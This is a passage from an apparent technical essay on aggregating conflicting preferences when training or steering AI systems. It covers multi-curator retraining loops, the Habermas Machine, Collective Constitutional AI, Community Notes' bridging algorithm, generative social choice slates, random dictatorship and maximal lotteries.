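### A counterexample, and the size of the pool

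With equal weights, the example appears to have all three properties in Theorem 5. Both curators' exclusive favourites survive, swapping the reward functions changes nothing, and every mixed starting model leads to a 50/50 split. The process uses Bradley–Terry picks and repeated retraining, so the abstract's broad claim cannot be right. Theorem 5 can hold only for a narrower class of processes, such as filtering in turn, which is the only process *The Alignment Game* defines.

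The counterexample can work with finite pools, but they must have more than two members. With pools of two, curator 1 picks *a* from a mixed pair 80% of the time and curator 2 picks it 20% of the time. With equal weights these average to 50%, so the share of *a* stays at its starting value. The process then has coverage and symmetry but not independence of the start, as Theorem 5 predicts.

The next table gives the long-run share of a, calculated from the exact update for each pool size.

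| Pool size | Equal weights | Curator 1 has 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | same as at the start | 100% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | 50% | 82% |
| 10 | 50% | 70% |
| Very large | 50% | 67% |

Choosing between pairs of outputs is a poor way to preserve diversity. Unless the two sides are exactly balanced, the output that curators choose more often from mixed pairs takes over, as in a majority vote. With larger pools, a minority can find its favourite output even when that output is rare.

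Falahati and colleagues tested pools of between 16 and 1,024 outputs in a toy simulation. Small pools made the process slower and noisier, while all pools of 256 or more behaved almost identically. They conclude that the theory for infinite pools is a good approximation in practice. However, they did not test pools as small as the pairs that developers often show to annotators or the four pictures that Midjourney offers its users.

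### What the published theorem assumes

Falahati and colleagues do not use the argument from Nash welfare above. They instead track how much weight the model gives to each curator's *basin*, the set of outputs whose reward is within a small distance ε of that curator's maximum. Besides bounded rewards and very large pools, they make three assumptions:

- The basins do not overlap, and the starting model gives some weight to each.
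- In every round, the bracket in the update rule is below 1, by at least a fixed margin, for every output outside the basins.
- Each curator rates the other's basin clearly lower than its own. The gaps, Δ₁ and Δ₂, measure how much lower.

By the assumption about the bracket, the weight outside the basins shrinks by at least a fixed percentage each round, so nearly all the weight ends up in the two basins. How it divides between them depends on *leakage*, the extent to which one curator's picks reinforce the other's basin. For curator 1, the leakage factor is at most

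κ₁ = exp(−(Δ₁ − 2ε))

and κ₂ is defined in the same way.

Once almost nothing remains outside the basins, let s be the share in curator 1's basin. At least s/(s + κ₁(1 − s)) of curator 1's picks come from its own basin, so the basin's next share is at least q times that fraction. This is larger than s whenever s is below (q − κ₁)/(1 − κ₁), so the share cannot stay below that level. Applying the argument to curator 2 gives an upper limit. If κ₁ < q < 1 − κ₂, then in the long run

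(q − κ₁)/(1 − κ₁) ≤ s ≤ q/(1 − κ₂)

In the example with a and b, both leakage factors are 1/4, so with equal weights the theorem bounds a's share between 33% and 67%. The exact share is 50%. As leakage approaches zero, both bounds approach q.

If each curator is indifferent among the outputs in a basin, the relative proportions of those outputs never change. So when a curator has several equally good favourites, the final model depends partly on the starting model. This doesn't happen in the counterexample to Theorem 5, because each curator there has a single favourite.

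The assumption about outputs outside the basins is harder to check than it looks, because it concerns every round and not just the rewards. Falahati and colleagues say that an output that violates it should be included in the analysis as a "compromise basin" rather than treated as low-reward background. But their extension to several curators gives each curator its own basin, so it does not determine what happens to an option that is nobody's favourite.

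### Adding a compromise

Suppose the model can also produce a compromise, c, for which exp(r) equals v for both curators. The weights are equal and the pools are very large.

If the model produces only a and b in equal amounts, Z₁ and Z₂ are both 2.5, and the bracket for c is v/2.5. If v is below 2.5, c vanishes and the 50/50 mixture remains. If the model produces only c, the brackets for a and b are both 2.5/v. If v is above 2.5, a and b vanish and only c remains. If v is exactly 2.5, all three can survive, in proportions that depend on the starting mixture.

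When the same curators filter in turn with full feedback, the output with the highest product of the two exp(r) values wins. The product is 4 for a and b and v² for c, so c takes over once v exceeds 2. When v is between 2 and 2.5, the same preferences produce diversity or consensus depending only on how the filtering is arranged. The table gives c's share when v is 2.2 and all three outputs start with equal shares.

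| After | Filtering side by side | Filtering in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 12% | 77% |
| 20 rounds | 4% | 96% |
| 40 rounds | 0.3% | 99.9% |

These calculations support Falahati's conclusion in his thesis that the way preferences enter the loop determines whether a model collapses, compromises or stays pluralistic.

The diverse result can be worse for both curators. At v = 2.2, the compromise c gives each curator a reward of ln 2.2, or about 0.79. The 50/50 mixture gives each of them ln 4 half the time and 0 otherwise, which averages about 0.69, so filtering side by side has produced a Pareto inefficient target. The mixture is efficient only if we measure each curator's utility by the average of exp(r), which is 2.5 for the mixture and 2.2 for c.

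The exponential favours outputs that somebody loves over outputs that everybody likes, and the effect grows with the strength of preference. Suppose the five stakeholders filter side by side, use their points as rewards, and all value C at 7. Everyone then prefers C to the 60/40 lottery, but with very large pools the loop removes C and settles almost exactly on the lottery. C would survive only if everyone valued it at more than about 9.3 out of 10. If the two groups filtered in turn, with full feedback, C would win because the groups' rewards for it sum to 14, against 10 for A or B.

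### In what sense the result is a bargain

Falahati and colleagues nevertheless describe the limit as a fair compromise, because it is a weighted Nash bargaining solution. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains, where a gain is how much better off a bargainer is than if talks had failed. In a weighted version, each gain has an exponent that represents that bargainer's bargaining power.

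The theorem takes one distribution over each curator's basin and considers only mixtures of the two, with a share α for curator 1's side. Each curator's fallback is a model that produces only the other side's outputs. Expected reward rises in a straight line with the share of a curator's own side, so the gains are α times one constant and 1 − α times another. The weighted product is therefore proportional to

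α^q · (1 − α)^(1 − q)

which is highest at α = q. The size of each curator's gain affects only the constants, so it has no effect on the answer. When leakage vanishes and each curator is indifferent within each basin, the loop also gives curator 1's side a share of q, so it reaches the bargaining solution.

This comparison excludes any compromise outside the basins. In the example with v = 2.2, the product of the two curators' expected rewards is about 0.62 for c and 0.48 for the 50/50 mixture. Two bargainers who could choose any output would therefore agree on c, which the loop eliminates. *Embrace the Diversity*, an earlier workshop paper by Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, describes competing preferences that "negotiate a fair allocation" over the model's outputs. The theorem supports that description only if the negotiation is limited to the two sides' favourites.

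### Experiments with images and text

In their simplest experiment, Falahati and colleagues used points on a plane. One curator favored points near (2, 2) and the other favored points near (8, 8), each penalizing points by their squared distance from its target. The model initially produced a single cloud of points between the targets. In each of 50 rounds, the curators picked 500 points from 100 candidates. With equal weights, the model ended with a cluster near each target, and when the researchers changed the weights, the cluster sizes changed accordingly. With only one curator, all the points gathered near its target.

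The design favored a split a little, because after the tenth round the researchers fitted two clusters to the data instead of one. But it did not force the points apart, since the clusters merged when the researchers moved the targets to within a distance of about 2. This distance roughly agrees with Nash welfare. If the curators choose by the standard Bradley–Terry formula, the update rule implies that a single compromise point is best up to a distance of √2, or about 1.4, and that the points should split beyond that.

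The researchers also applied the update rule directly, without training a model. The split typically differed from the weights by about 13 percentage points when the targets were 1 apart, but by less than 1 point when they were 2 or more apart.

The results on CIFAR-10 fit the theory less well. The researchers ran Ferbach and colleagues' set-up for 25 rounds, but with several curators, each rewarding images of one class. The table shows the entropy of the classes the model produced, which is 0 if every image belongs to one class and about 2.30 if all ten are equally common. The middle column shows the entropy if only the two favoured classes survived, in proportion to the weights.

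| Smaller weight | Entropy if shares matched weights | Measured entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 1.10 |

With equal weights, the measured entropy is too high for only two classes, so some images from the other eight must have remained. When the minority curator's weight, its share of the data, was 30% or less, its favourite class almost disappeared. Under the large-pool theory, this can happen only if leakage is severe, meaning that each curator picks its favourite class from a mixed pair less than 70% of the time. Otherwise, something other than curation, such as imperfect retraining, must have caused the loss.

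More preferences produced more variety. With equal weights, entropy rose from 1.10 for two preferences to 1.36 for three, 1.67 for four and 1.69 for five. The images also became more like real photographs, as measured by FID (lower is better), which was 100 for a single preference, 77.6 for two and 35.9 for five. Part of this improvement reflects the wider coverage of classes, because FID compares the images with photographs from all ten classes and a model that covers more of them will usually score better.

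The pattern was similar for rewards that did not name a class. Falahati and colleagues used three existing models that score images for appeal or quality. The final FID was 60 to 72 with one scorer, 52 to 58 with two and about 44 with all three. A reward's scores stayed varied mainly when the curation used that reward, so curating with two rewards did little to preserve variety in the third's scores.

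For text, they trained a small GPT-2 model with curators who wanted different numbers of words. The further apart the two targets were, the higher the entropy of the lengths remained. The model therefore did not settle on one length, but entropy alone cannot confirm the two groups of lengths that the theory predicts, because a broad spread between the targets could also keep entropy high.

The experiment closest to current practice used Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with one reward for helpfulness and another for safety. In each of 30 rounds, the model wrote 500 responses and then trained on the selected ones. Training on either reward alone made the model worse on the other. Weighting the two equally kept both scores competitive and kept a measure of varied wording at about 0.60, compared with 0.47 to 0.49 for either reward alone.

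This is evidence that mixing rewards can reduce degradation, but it doesn't test the theorem about separate basins, because a response can be both helpful and safe, so the two sets of good outputs probably overlap. The average scores also don't show which kind of diversity survived. A model that mixed helpful but unsafe answers with safe but useless ones could have the same averages as a model whose answers were all moderately good on both counts, which is the model a developer would want.

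### Several models that learn from one another

The theorems so far assume that all the curators feed one model. Zhang and colleagues found that extra curation can backfire when models also train on each other's outputs, and a small calculation shows how.

Suppose two models write captions, and we score each model's captions for accuracy and detail, with 0 as the level without curation. The first model's users care only about accuracy. Their picks raise its accuracy score by 1 but lower its detail score by 1.5. The second model then learns from the first. Its accuracy score becomes half the first model's detail score, and its detail score becomes the average of the first model's two scores. The first model then learns from the second, and its users' picks again add 1 to accuracy and subtract 1.5 from detail.

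The first model's accuracy is 1 after the first round, then 0.25, 0.125 and −0.125, and it eventually settles at −1. Each batch of curated data, taken alone, makes the model more accurate. But curation also reduces detail, which makes the second model less accurate, and the first model learns from its less accurate captions. In the long run, doubling the curation would double the loss of accuracy.

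Zhang and colleagues give a similar example with a text model and an image model, in which the effect of curation also changes sign. But with their numbers, retraining would not approach the long-run state they calculate, because part of any deviation from that state grows by about 64% with each exchange between the models. The calculation with captions does converge, so the effect can also change sign in a stable system.

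They prove that two such models settle into a unique stable state if each trains on a large enough fraction of real data. More curation is then sure to help a model if the curated data pushes it in close enough to the direction its users want and the exchange between the models does not distort that direction too much.

Their CIFAR-10 experiment used two image models, one whose users preferred warm colours and one whose users preferred cool colours. Half of each model's training data was real and half was curated. The researchers then added 2,000 curated images for the warm model, which raised its curated share to 60%.

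Extra curation improved the warm model by its users' standard when no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model. In a setting where the cool model supplied a larger share, extra curation made the warm model worse. When the two models depended strongly on each other, both scored poorly and extra curation made little difference.

A curator's stated weight may therefore differ from its actual influence. A developer can reserve half the picks for one group and still give another group more influence by importing data the second group has filtered.

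### Who sets the weights

Falahati and colleagues say that q may represent how common each group of users is, or a policy choice about how much influence each preference should have. The two interpretations can lead to different models. For the five stakeholders, counting people gives A and B weights of 60% and 40%, while treating the two groups as equals gives 50% each. The update rule works equally well with either pair of weights, so it is no basis for choosing between them.

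Weights can also arise without anyone choosing them. If many users pick from their own pools and the developer combines the results, each person's weight is their share of the picks, so heavy users count for more. *The Alignment Game* treats the Public as one curator with one reward function, but the groups in a divided public act as separate curators filtering side by side. Suppose two groups make 60% and 40% of the picks, from pools of four, and users always pick their favourite when they see it. The model would then end up producing the larger group's favourite about 68% of the time. The developer can preserve both groups' favourites this way without knowing which group anyone belongs to, but it loses this advantage if it fits a single reward function to everyone's picks and uses that to filter.

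Curators can still gain by exaggerating their preferences. In the large-pool example with a and b, curator 1 could raise a's long-run share from 50% to 67% by picking a every time. Curator 2 could bring the shares back to 50% by always picking b. Exaggeration has a limited effect here, but when curators filter in turn, one who exaggerates enough can take over the model completely. A curator who always picks its favourite from very large pools fills its whole share of the data with that favourite, whatever the other curator does.

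This protection depends on the weights staying fixed and on the minority choosing decisively. If the Owner sets its own weight to 80% and both curators keep choosing with odds of 4 to 1, the Public's favourite still disappears, even though the Public supplies 20% of the data in every round.

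## Systems that look for agreement across groups

When two curators filter side by side, each protects its own favourites, and the process can eliminate a compromise that both prefer to the mixture. Several systems instead search for written text that opposing groups both accept, and people can add new options by writing them. If the five stakeholders value C at only 4, somebody may be able to write a version that all five value at 7. But a writer can also try to win acceptance by committing to very little.

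### How the Habermas Machine finds a statement

The Habermas Machine is an AI mediator that researchers at Google DeepMind built for small groups of people who disagree about politics. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the procedure, which usually involves five people:

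1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, judging by what that person wrote.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings, and the participants then rank the leading drafts themselves.
5. Each person writes a critique of the winning statement. The system drafts revised versions, and the group ranks those too.

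According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), the rule for combining rankings is the Schulze method. It compares every pair of options by majority vote, and if the majorities form a cycle, it also counts indirect victories, each as strong as the smallest majority in its chain. In Mishra's example, option 1 beats option 2 with 55%, option 2 beats option 3 with 75%, and option 3 beats option 1 with 70%, which forms a cycle. Option 2 ranks above option 1 because its indirect victory, by way of option 3, has a strength of 70%, against 55% for option 1's direct victory. Option 2 also ranks above option 3, because its direct victory of 75% is stronger than option 3's indirect victory of 55%, so option 2 wins.

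Under this rule, near-copies of a statement don't split its votes. But an option that beats each of the others by a majority always wins, so the five stakeholders would get A. The rule guarantees nothing to a minority, and the vote can only choose among the drafts, even if the minority finds none of them acceptable. In a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the original system had no special mechanism to make its drafts diverse or representative and only prevented exact duplicates.

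### Human mediators, minorities and changes of mind

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. For the comparison with human mediators, 439 of them formed 75 groups, and one member of each group acted as the mediator. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for writing statements that the group preferred, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

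A separate panel of 155 people judged the machine's statements to be clearer and more informative than the human ones, so vagueness probably does not explain why people preferred them. The panel found no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or in whether they included the minority's view.

To measure the minority's influence, Tessler and colleagues converted each text into a list of numbers and located it on a line between "agree" and "disagree". People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The researchers suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, which prompts the minority to criticise it, and the revision then moves towards the minority's view. In the three main sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the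 first one 64% to 68% of the time. However, the minority may not accept a text even if its position on this line is fair.

The groups also became less divided. If 80% of a group agreed with a proposal and 20% disagreed, the researchers scored its agreement as 60 points. This score rose by about 8 points on average, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. When 372 other people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, agreement did not change. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the effect may come from mediation in general rather than from the AI.

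Opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. In rounds that began with a disagreement, the majority grew 29–32% of the time and the minority grew 20–26% of the time. The procedure therefore created some of the agreement it ended with. This is desirable if people changed their minds for good reasons and less so if they gave in to the group, but the figures do not show why opinions moved. However, groups that saw more majority-leaning statements were no more likely to move towards the majority.

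A virtual citizens' assembly also brought together 200 people who were demographically representative of the UK. On five of nine questions, there was some evidence that separate groups moved in the same direction. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60% to 75%, but opinions on Brexit did not change.

### Later tests and criticism

No independent team seems to have repeated these experiments with new groups of people. Some later researchers have used language models to test the system's statements instead. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, replaced the simulated election with an egalitarian rule. Their method builds a statement a few words at a time and keeps the versions that best suit the worst-off participant.

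To measure how well a statement fit a participant, they prompted a language model with that participant's opinion and calculated how unlikely the statement's wording was under the model. They then recorded the worst score in each group. Across three questions from the original experiments, these worst scores averaged 2.87 for their best method, 9.67 for a version of the Habermas Machine built from a newer model, and 15.69 for the original Habermas Machine, where lower is better.

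This gap probably exaggerates the improvement, because Blair and Larson's method searched directly for low scores on this measure and the same language model wrote and scored their statements. They also found that a similar measure correlated only fairly weakly with people's own ratings of statements about abortion. People might not notice the difference, or might even prefer the older statements.

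*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* provides more direct evidence about minorities. This 2025 study had language models summarise 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. Participants had said whether they considered their view a minority one. Every model represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. Summaries differ from consensus statements, and a text covering 1,000 people has less room for unusual views than one covering five, but a mediator for large groups would face the same difficulty.

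Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that extending the system to large groups and optimising for endorsement might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They propose working in stages. For instance, 1,000 residents could form 100 tables of ten, and the system would look for agreement at each table, then among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. People could inspect the statement at every stage.

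If each stage follows a majority, a minority can decide the final outcome. Six people out of ten can decide a table's position, six tables out of ten can decide a cluster's, and six clusters out of ten can decide the assembly's, so 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 people out of 1,000 could prevail if they sat in the right places. Random seating makes this very unlikely, but it also makes it hard for minority views to advance. A view held by 20% of people has a majority at fewer than one table in a hundred, so at nearly every table it reaches the next stage only if other people include it in the table's statement.

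Other critics question the aim itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it, since he did not want discussion to be steered towards consensus. It also reports Palomo Hernández's objection that the choice of training data, objective and aggregation method already reflects a view of what deliberation is for. In their original paper, the Habermas Machine's designers reply to a similar worry that a group statement can describe several views, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement that remains. Such a statement is consensual in a weaker sense, because people can endorse it without accepting any decision about the disagreement.

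### Does vagueness win agreement?

Politicians often assume that vague wording makes agreement easier, because each side can read what it likes into the text. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested this idea. They count a statement as ambiguous if people disagree about what it permits in particular cases. If a share x of judgments hold that it permits a case, its score for that case is

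4 · x · (1 − x)

The score is 0 if everyone agrees, 0.36 if opinion is split 90% to 10%, and 1 if it is evenly split. A statement's ambiguity is its average score over many cases. The researchers had a language model invent the cases and play the part of 30 different people judging them.

They applied the measure to four consultations on Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. One consultation was about ride-hailing in Taiwan, and the other three were about climate policy in Austria. Polis uses the votes to sort participants into opinion groups, and each of these consultations had two. The researchers measured a statement's cross-group support by its agreement rate in the group that agreed with it less. More ambiguous statements did not get more cross-group support in any of the four consultations.

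The Habermas Machine's more ambiguous statements received fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more "slightly agree" and neutral ones, while disagreement hardly changed. Ambiguity seems to have made supporters less enthusiastic without winning over opponents.

This evidence is suggestive but not strong. In the one comparison with real people, on 20 university speech policies, the simulated scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with the human ones. The analysis of agreement is also correlational, so differences in length or tone could explain the result. Ambiguity is also not quite the same as blandness, since a statement like "The voting age is an important question" is clear but doesn't settle anything.

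### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to write a constitution for a language model, in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. The constitution is a list of principles that the model uses to evaluate its own outputs during training. About 1,000 Americans contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The organisers selected statements that had support across the opinion groups.

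When there are two groups, Polis scores a statement by multiplying their agreement rates. Suppose one group has 900 members and the other has 100. If 95% of the large group and 30% of the small group agree with a statement, it has 88.5% support overall but a score of 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285. A statement with 75% support in both groups scores higher, at 0.56, even though fewer people agree with it.

The product ignores the sizes of the groups, so a small group can keep a popular statement out. This protects only the groups that the software identifies. If a minority of 5% votes like the majority on most topics, the software will probably group its members with the majority, and their few distinctive votes will hardly affect the score.

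This selection rule leaves out whatever divides the groups. The rejected statements included one that AI should put the common good before individual rights and another that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. The public constitution includes neither, but a model still has to respond when individual and collective interests conflict. People who accept the same principles can also disagree about how to weigh them. Nearly everyone may want a model to be honest and kind but disagree about what it should tell someone who has written a bad novel.

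The organisers also had some influence, because they removed hateful or irrelevant statements, merged similar ones and reworded the results for training. Like the Owner in the curation loop, they decided which options remained available, but they left far more of the choice to the public.

About half the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. The public's version emphasized objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more. Anthropic trained one model with each constitution and found that the two did about equally well on language and math tests, and that people considered them equally helpful and harmless. Their political leanings were also similar. The model trained with the public constitution showed less bias on a test that covers nine social categories, including disability.

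The comparison does not show how much the selection rule contributed, because the two constitutions also had different authors. A simple majority vote among the same 1,000 people might have led to much the same model. In 2024, Anthropic added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The company wrote the constitution it published in January 2026 itself, rather than basing it on a public vote.

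### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes is a fact-checking system on the social network X that looks for agreement across groups. Volunteers write notes that correct misleading posts or add context to them, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to the public only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Otherwise, only the volunteers can see it (*Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, 2026).

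X infers the volunteers' viewpoints from their past ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, set out the basic model, which predicts the rating that user u will give note n on a scale from 0 to 1:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

Here μ is the general level of ratings and iᵤ is the user's tendency to rate notes generously. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the user and the note on a line, and their product is positive if both are on the same side of zero. The remaining term, iₙ, is the approval that viewpoint does not explain. The technique is called *matrix factorisation* because it explains a large table of ratings with a few numbers for each user and each note.

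According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note counts as helpful if iₙ is at least 0.40 and as unhelpful if it is −0.08 or less. Suppose μ is 0.4, no user is especially generous, and there are two camps, at +1 and −1 on the line. If both camps have rated a note many times, the best fit makes μ + iₙ equal to the average of the two camps' ratings. The table shows three notes for which 90% of the raters are in the first camp.

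| Note | First camp finds it helpful | Second camp finds it helpful | All raters | iₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.40 |
| 3 | 100% | 60% | 96% | 0.40 |

Notes 2 and 3 reach the threshold, but note 1 does not, even though a larger share of raters liked it than liked note 2. The two camps have equal weight, but the second has one ninth as many raters, so each of its ratings counts nine times as much as one from the first.

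If only the first camp has rated a note, the ratings cannot separate iₙ from fₙ. The split then depends on the penalties that keep both numbers small. Because the penalty on iₙ is five times as heavy, the model attributes most of the approval to viewpoint, and iₙ comes to only about 0.1 even if everyone in the first camp finds the note helpful.

### What Community Notes leaves unpublished

Andreou and Sirivianos analysed the public data up to June 2026, which includes over 200 million ratings. Of the 2.33 million notes with enough ratings to study, X had published 10.85%. The share of all notes is presumably lower, since the analysis excluded notes with fewer than five ratings. The rate depends heavily on the subject:

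| Subject | Notes published | Average distance from the political centre |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% | 0.27 |
| AI and technology | 21.7% | 0.28 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% | 0.31 |
| COVID and vaccines | 9.0% | 0.44 |
| Elections | 7.4% | 0.50 |
| Immigration | 6.7% | 0.53 |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% | 0.40 |

These rates are approximate because the two researchers sorted notes by English-centred keywords, which matched only about a fifth of the notes to a subject. But we would expect this pattern from the rule. Almost everyone dislikes fraud, so a note about a fake giveaway easily gets approval from both camps. On immigration, most notes stay hidden and readers see the original post without a correction.

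A low publication rate does not prove that X is hiding good notes. Note writers tend to write for their own side, and 71% of notes fall in the same camp as their writer, compared with 50% expected by chance. Many of the unpublished notes on immigration may deserve to stay unpublished. But Andreou and Sirivianos cite a simulation by Truong and colleagues in which the algorithm suppressed a substantial share of helpful notes and small coordinated groups could influence which notes appeared.

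The model's single line may also miss some disagreements. When Andreou and Sirivianos added a second dimension, the model's predictions became about 6% more accurate on ratings it was not trained on, while a third dimension helped very little. The first dimension resembles the left-right political divide. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, because notes on COVID and Ukraine have the most extreme scores on it.

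They then looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided people politically. X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second dimension, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Adding the second dimension to the model would not by itself get the divisive notes published, because their iₙ is low with or without it. The designers would also have to decide which disagreements a note must bridge. Requiring agreement across both dimensions would be stricter than the present rule, and accepting agreement across either one would be more permissive.

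Some notes stay hidden because too few people rate them. Greek notes have a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X publishes only 7.8% of the Greek ones. After Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the rate was 11.7%, close to the overall average. The rule requires people from both camps to rate a note, and in a small language community they may not.

### Generative social choice

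A system that publishes only what opposing groups agree on will publish little when they agree on almost nothing. *Generative social choice* returns a short list of statements, called a slate, rather than a single one, so that every sizeable group has a statement that represents it. Fish, Gölz and colleagues define this guarantee, which they call *balanced justified representation*, in *Generative Social Choice* (2023).

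Suppose there are 100 people and a slate of five statements. The method assigns 20 people to each statement. It guarantees that if any group of 20 or more people all rate some statement at or above a given level, at least one of them rates their assigned statement at or above that level too. This means that a group of that size with a shared view cannot all be poorly represented.

The method fills the slate one statement at a time. It uses a language model to search for a statement with 20 strong supporters, and scores each candidate by how much the least enthusiastic of its top 20 supporters likes it. The method then adds the winning statement to the slate, removes its 20 supporters, and continues the search with the remaining 80 people.

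To see why this works, suppose a group of at least 20 could still object. Just before the first member left, the whole group was still available, so the model could have chosen the statement they all rate at or above the level in question. It chose one whose top 20 supporters all rate it at least that highly. The member who left was one of those 20 and so is not poorly represented, which contradicts the assumption that the group could object.

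The size of the slate determines how strong the guarantee is. With one place, a group can object only if it includes everybody. In the example with five stakeholders, A, B and C therefore pass, and D fails because all five prefer C to it. With two places, the slate can contain A and B, which gives everyone their favourite. In the example with 100 people, a group of 19 has no guarantee, however strongly its members feel.

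In a trial on abortion policy, 84 of 100 American participants felt that a slate of five statements represented them "excellently" or "exceptionally". This is a good result on a subject where a single consensus statement would be hard to find. But representing people with a slate is easier than getting them to agree, since each person needs to like only one of the five statements and can reject the other four.

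The proof also assumes that the language model always finds the best statement and correctly predicts people's ratings. Blair and Larson object that when researchers simply ask a model to maximise a goal, nobody can see how it interprets the goal or which parts of people's opinions it emphasises. Some of the power to set the agenda then passes from the organisers to the model.

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) present a later version in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, where statements can use up different amounts of the slate's total limit, for example according to their length. They point out that a slate with one statement for an opinion and one against it can be highly misleading if far more people hold one view than the other. Their guarantee therefore gives each opinion space roughly in proportion to how common it is. If 90% of people hold one view and 10% the other,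 a 1,000-word slate should give the two views about 900 and 100 words.

A slate works well as a report on public opinion, and an AI model could use one to answer a controversial question by setting out the main views. It is less useful when people need a decision. If the five stakeholders can build only one hospital, a slate that contains both A and B still leaves them to choose between the two.

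## Lotteries and proportional shares: one target that keeps disagreement

Unlike a slate, a lottery over A and B settles where the five stakeholders will build their hospital. It is also a single target containing both groups' choices, and it is as definite as A because its probabilities stay fixed until people's preferences change.

Rules that return lotteries can still return different ones for the same preferences. For the five stakeholders, one rule returns the 60/40 split, while another, which researchers have adapted for training language models, puts all the weight on A.

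### Drawing one person's favourite

*Random dictatorship* draws one person, with probabilities fixed in advance, and picks that person's favourite option. If everyone has the same chance, an option's probability equals the share of people who rank it first. The rule is then anonymous, and in a large group it is also stable, because one person can shift the target only slightly. If one person in a thousand switches from A to B, the probabilities of A and B each change by 0.1 percentage points, whereas a single switch can reverse a majority vote.

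Random dictatorship is also strategyproof. A ballot matters only if its owner is drawn, and then an honest ballot gets the owner their favourite.

*Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) recounts Gibbard's 1977 proof that random dictatorships are the only rules that are both strategyproof and *ex post efficient*, meaning that an option has no chance of winning if there is another option that everyone prefers to it. The theorem assumes at least three options and rankings without ties. Strategyproof here means that misreporting never raises anyone's expected utility, whatever utilities are consistent with their ranking. If the rule must also be anonymous, everyone needs the same chance of being picked as dictator, so the 60/40 lottery is the only possible target for the five stakeholders.

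The drawback is that random dictatorship never chooses a compromise that is nobody's favourite. If all five valued C at 7, they would all prefer C to the lottery, but random dictatorship would still choose between A and B. A and B are each efficient as single options, but the lottery over them is not efficient *ex ante*, meaning when people judge it before the draw.

### Maximal lotteries

A *maximal lottery* uses head-to-head majorities instead of first choices. For any two options x and y, the majority margin is

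M(x, y) = share who prefer x to y − share who prefer y to x

In a two-player zero-sum game, each player chooses an option without seeing the other's choice. If the first player chooses x and the second chooses y, the first wins M(x, y) points and the second loses the same number. A maximal lottery is a random way of choosing that at least breaks even on average, whatever the opponent does. Halpern and colleagues credit Germain Kreweras with the idea and Peter Fishburn with its systematic development. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a lottery exists.

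Among the five stakeholders, A beats both B and C by three votes to two, a margin of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A player who always chooses A never loses, and on average wins points from any player who sometimes chooses B or C. The maximal lottery therefore gives A a probability of 100% and B a probability of zero, even though two stakeholders favour B.

When majority preferences form a cycle, the lottery gives more than one option a positive probability. In a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Condorcet's three voters produce three equal margins of 1/3, so each option gets a probability of one third. In Mishra's example, option 1 beats option 2 by 0.1, option 2 beats option 3 by 0.5, and option 3 beats option 1 by 0.4, so options 1, 2 and 3 get probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

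| Option | Ranked first by | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50% |
| 2 | 45% | 40% |
| 3 | 25% | 10% |

To check this, suppose the opponent always chooses option 1. The lottery loses 0.1 points when it picks option 2, which happens 40% of the time, and wins 0.4 points when it picks option 3, which happens 10% of the time. The expected loss and gain cancel out, as they do against the other two options. The lottery's probabilities differ a lot from the options' shares of first choices, so it is not a form of proportional representation.

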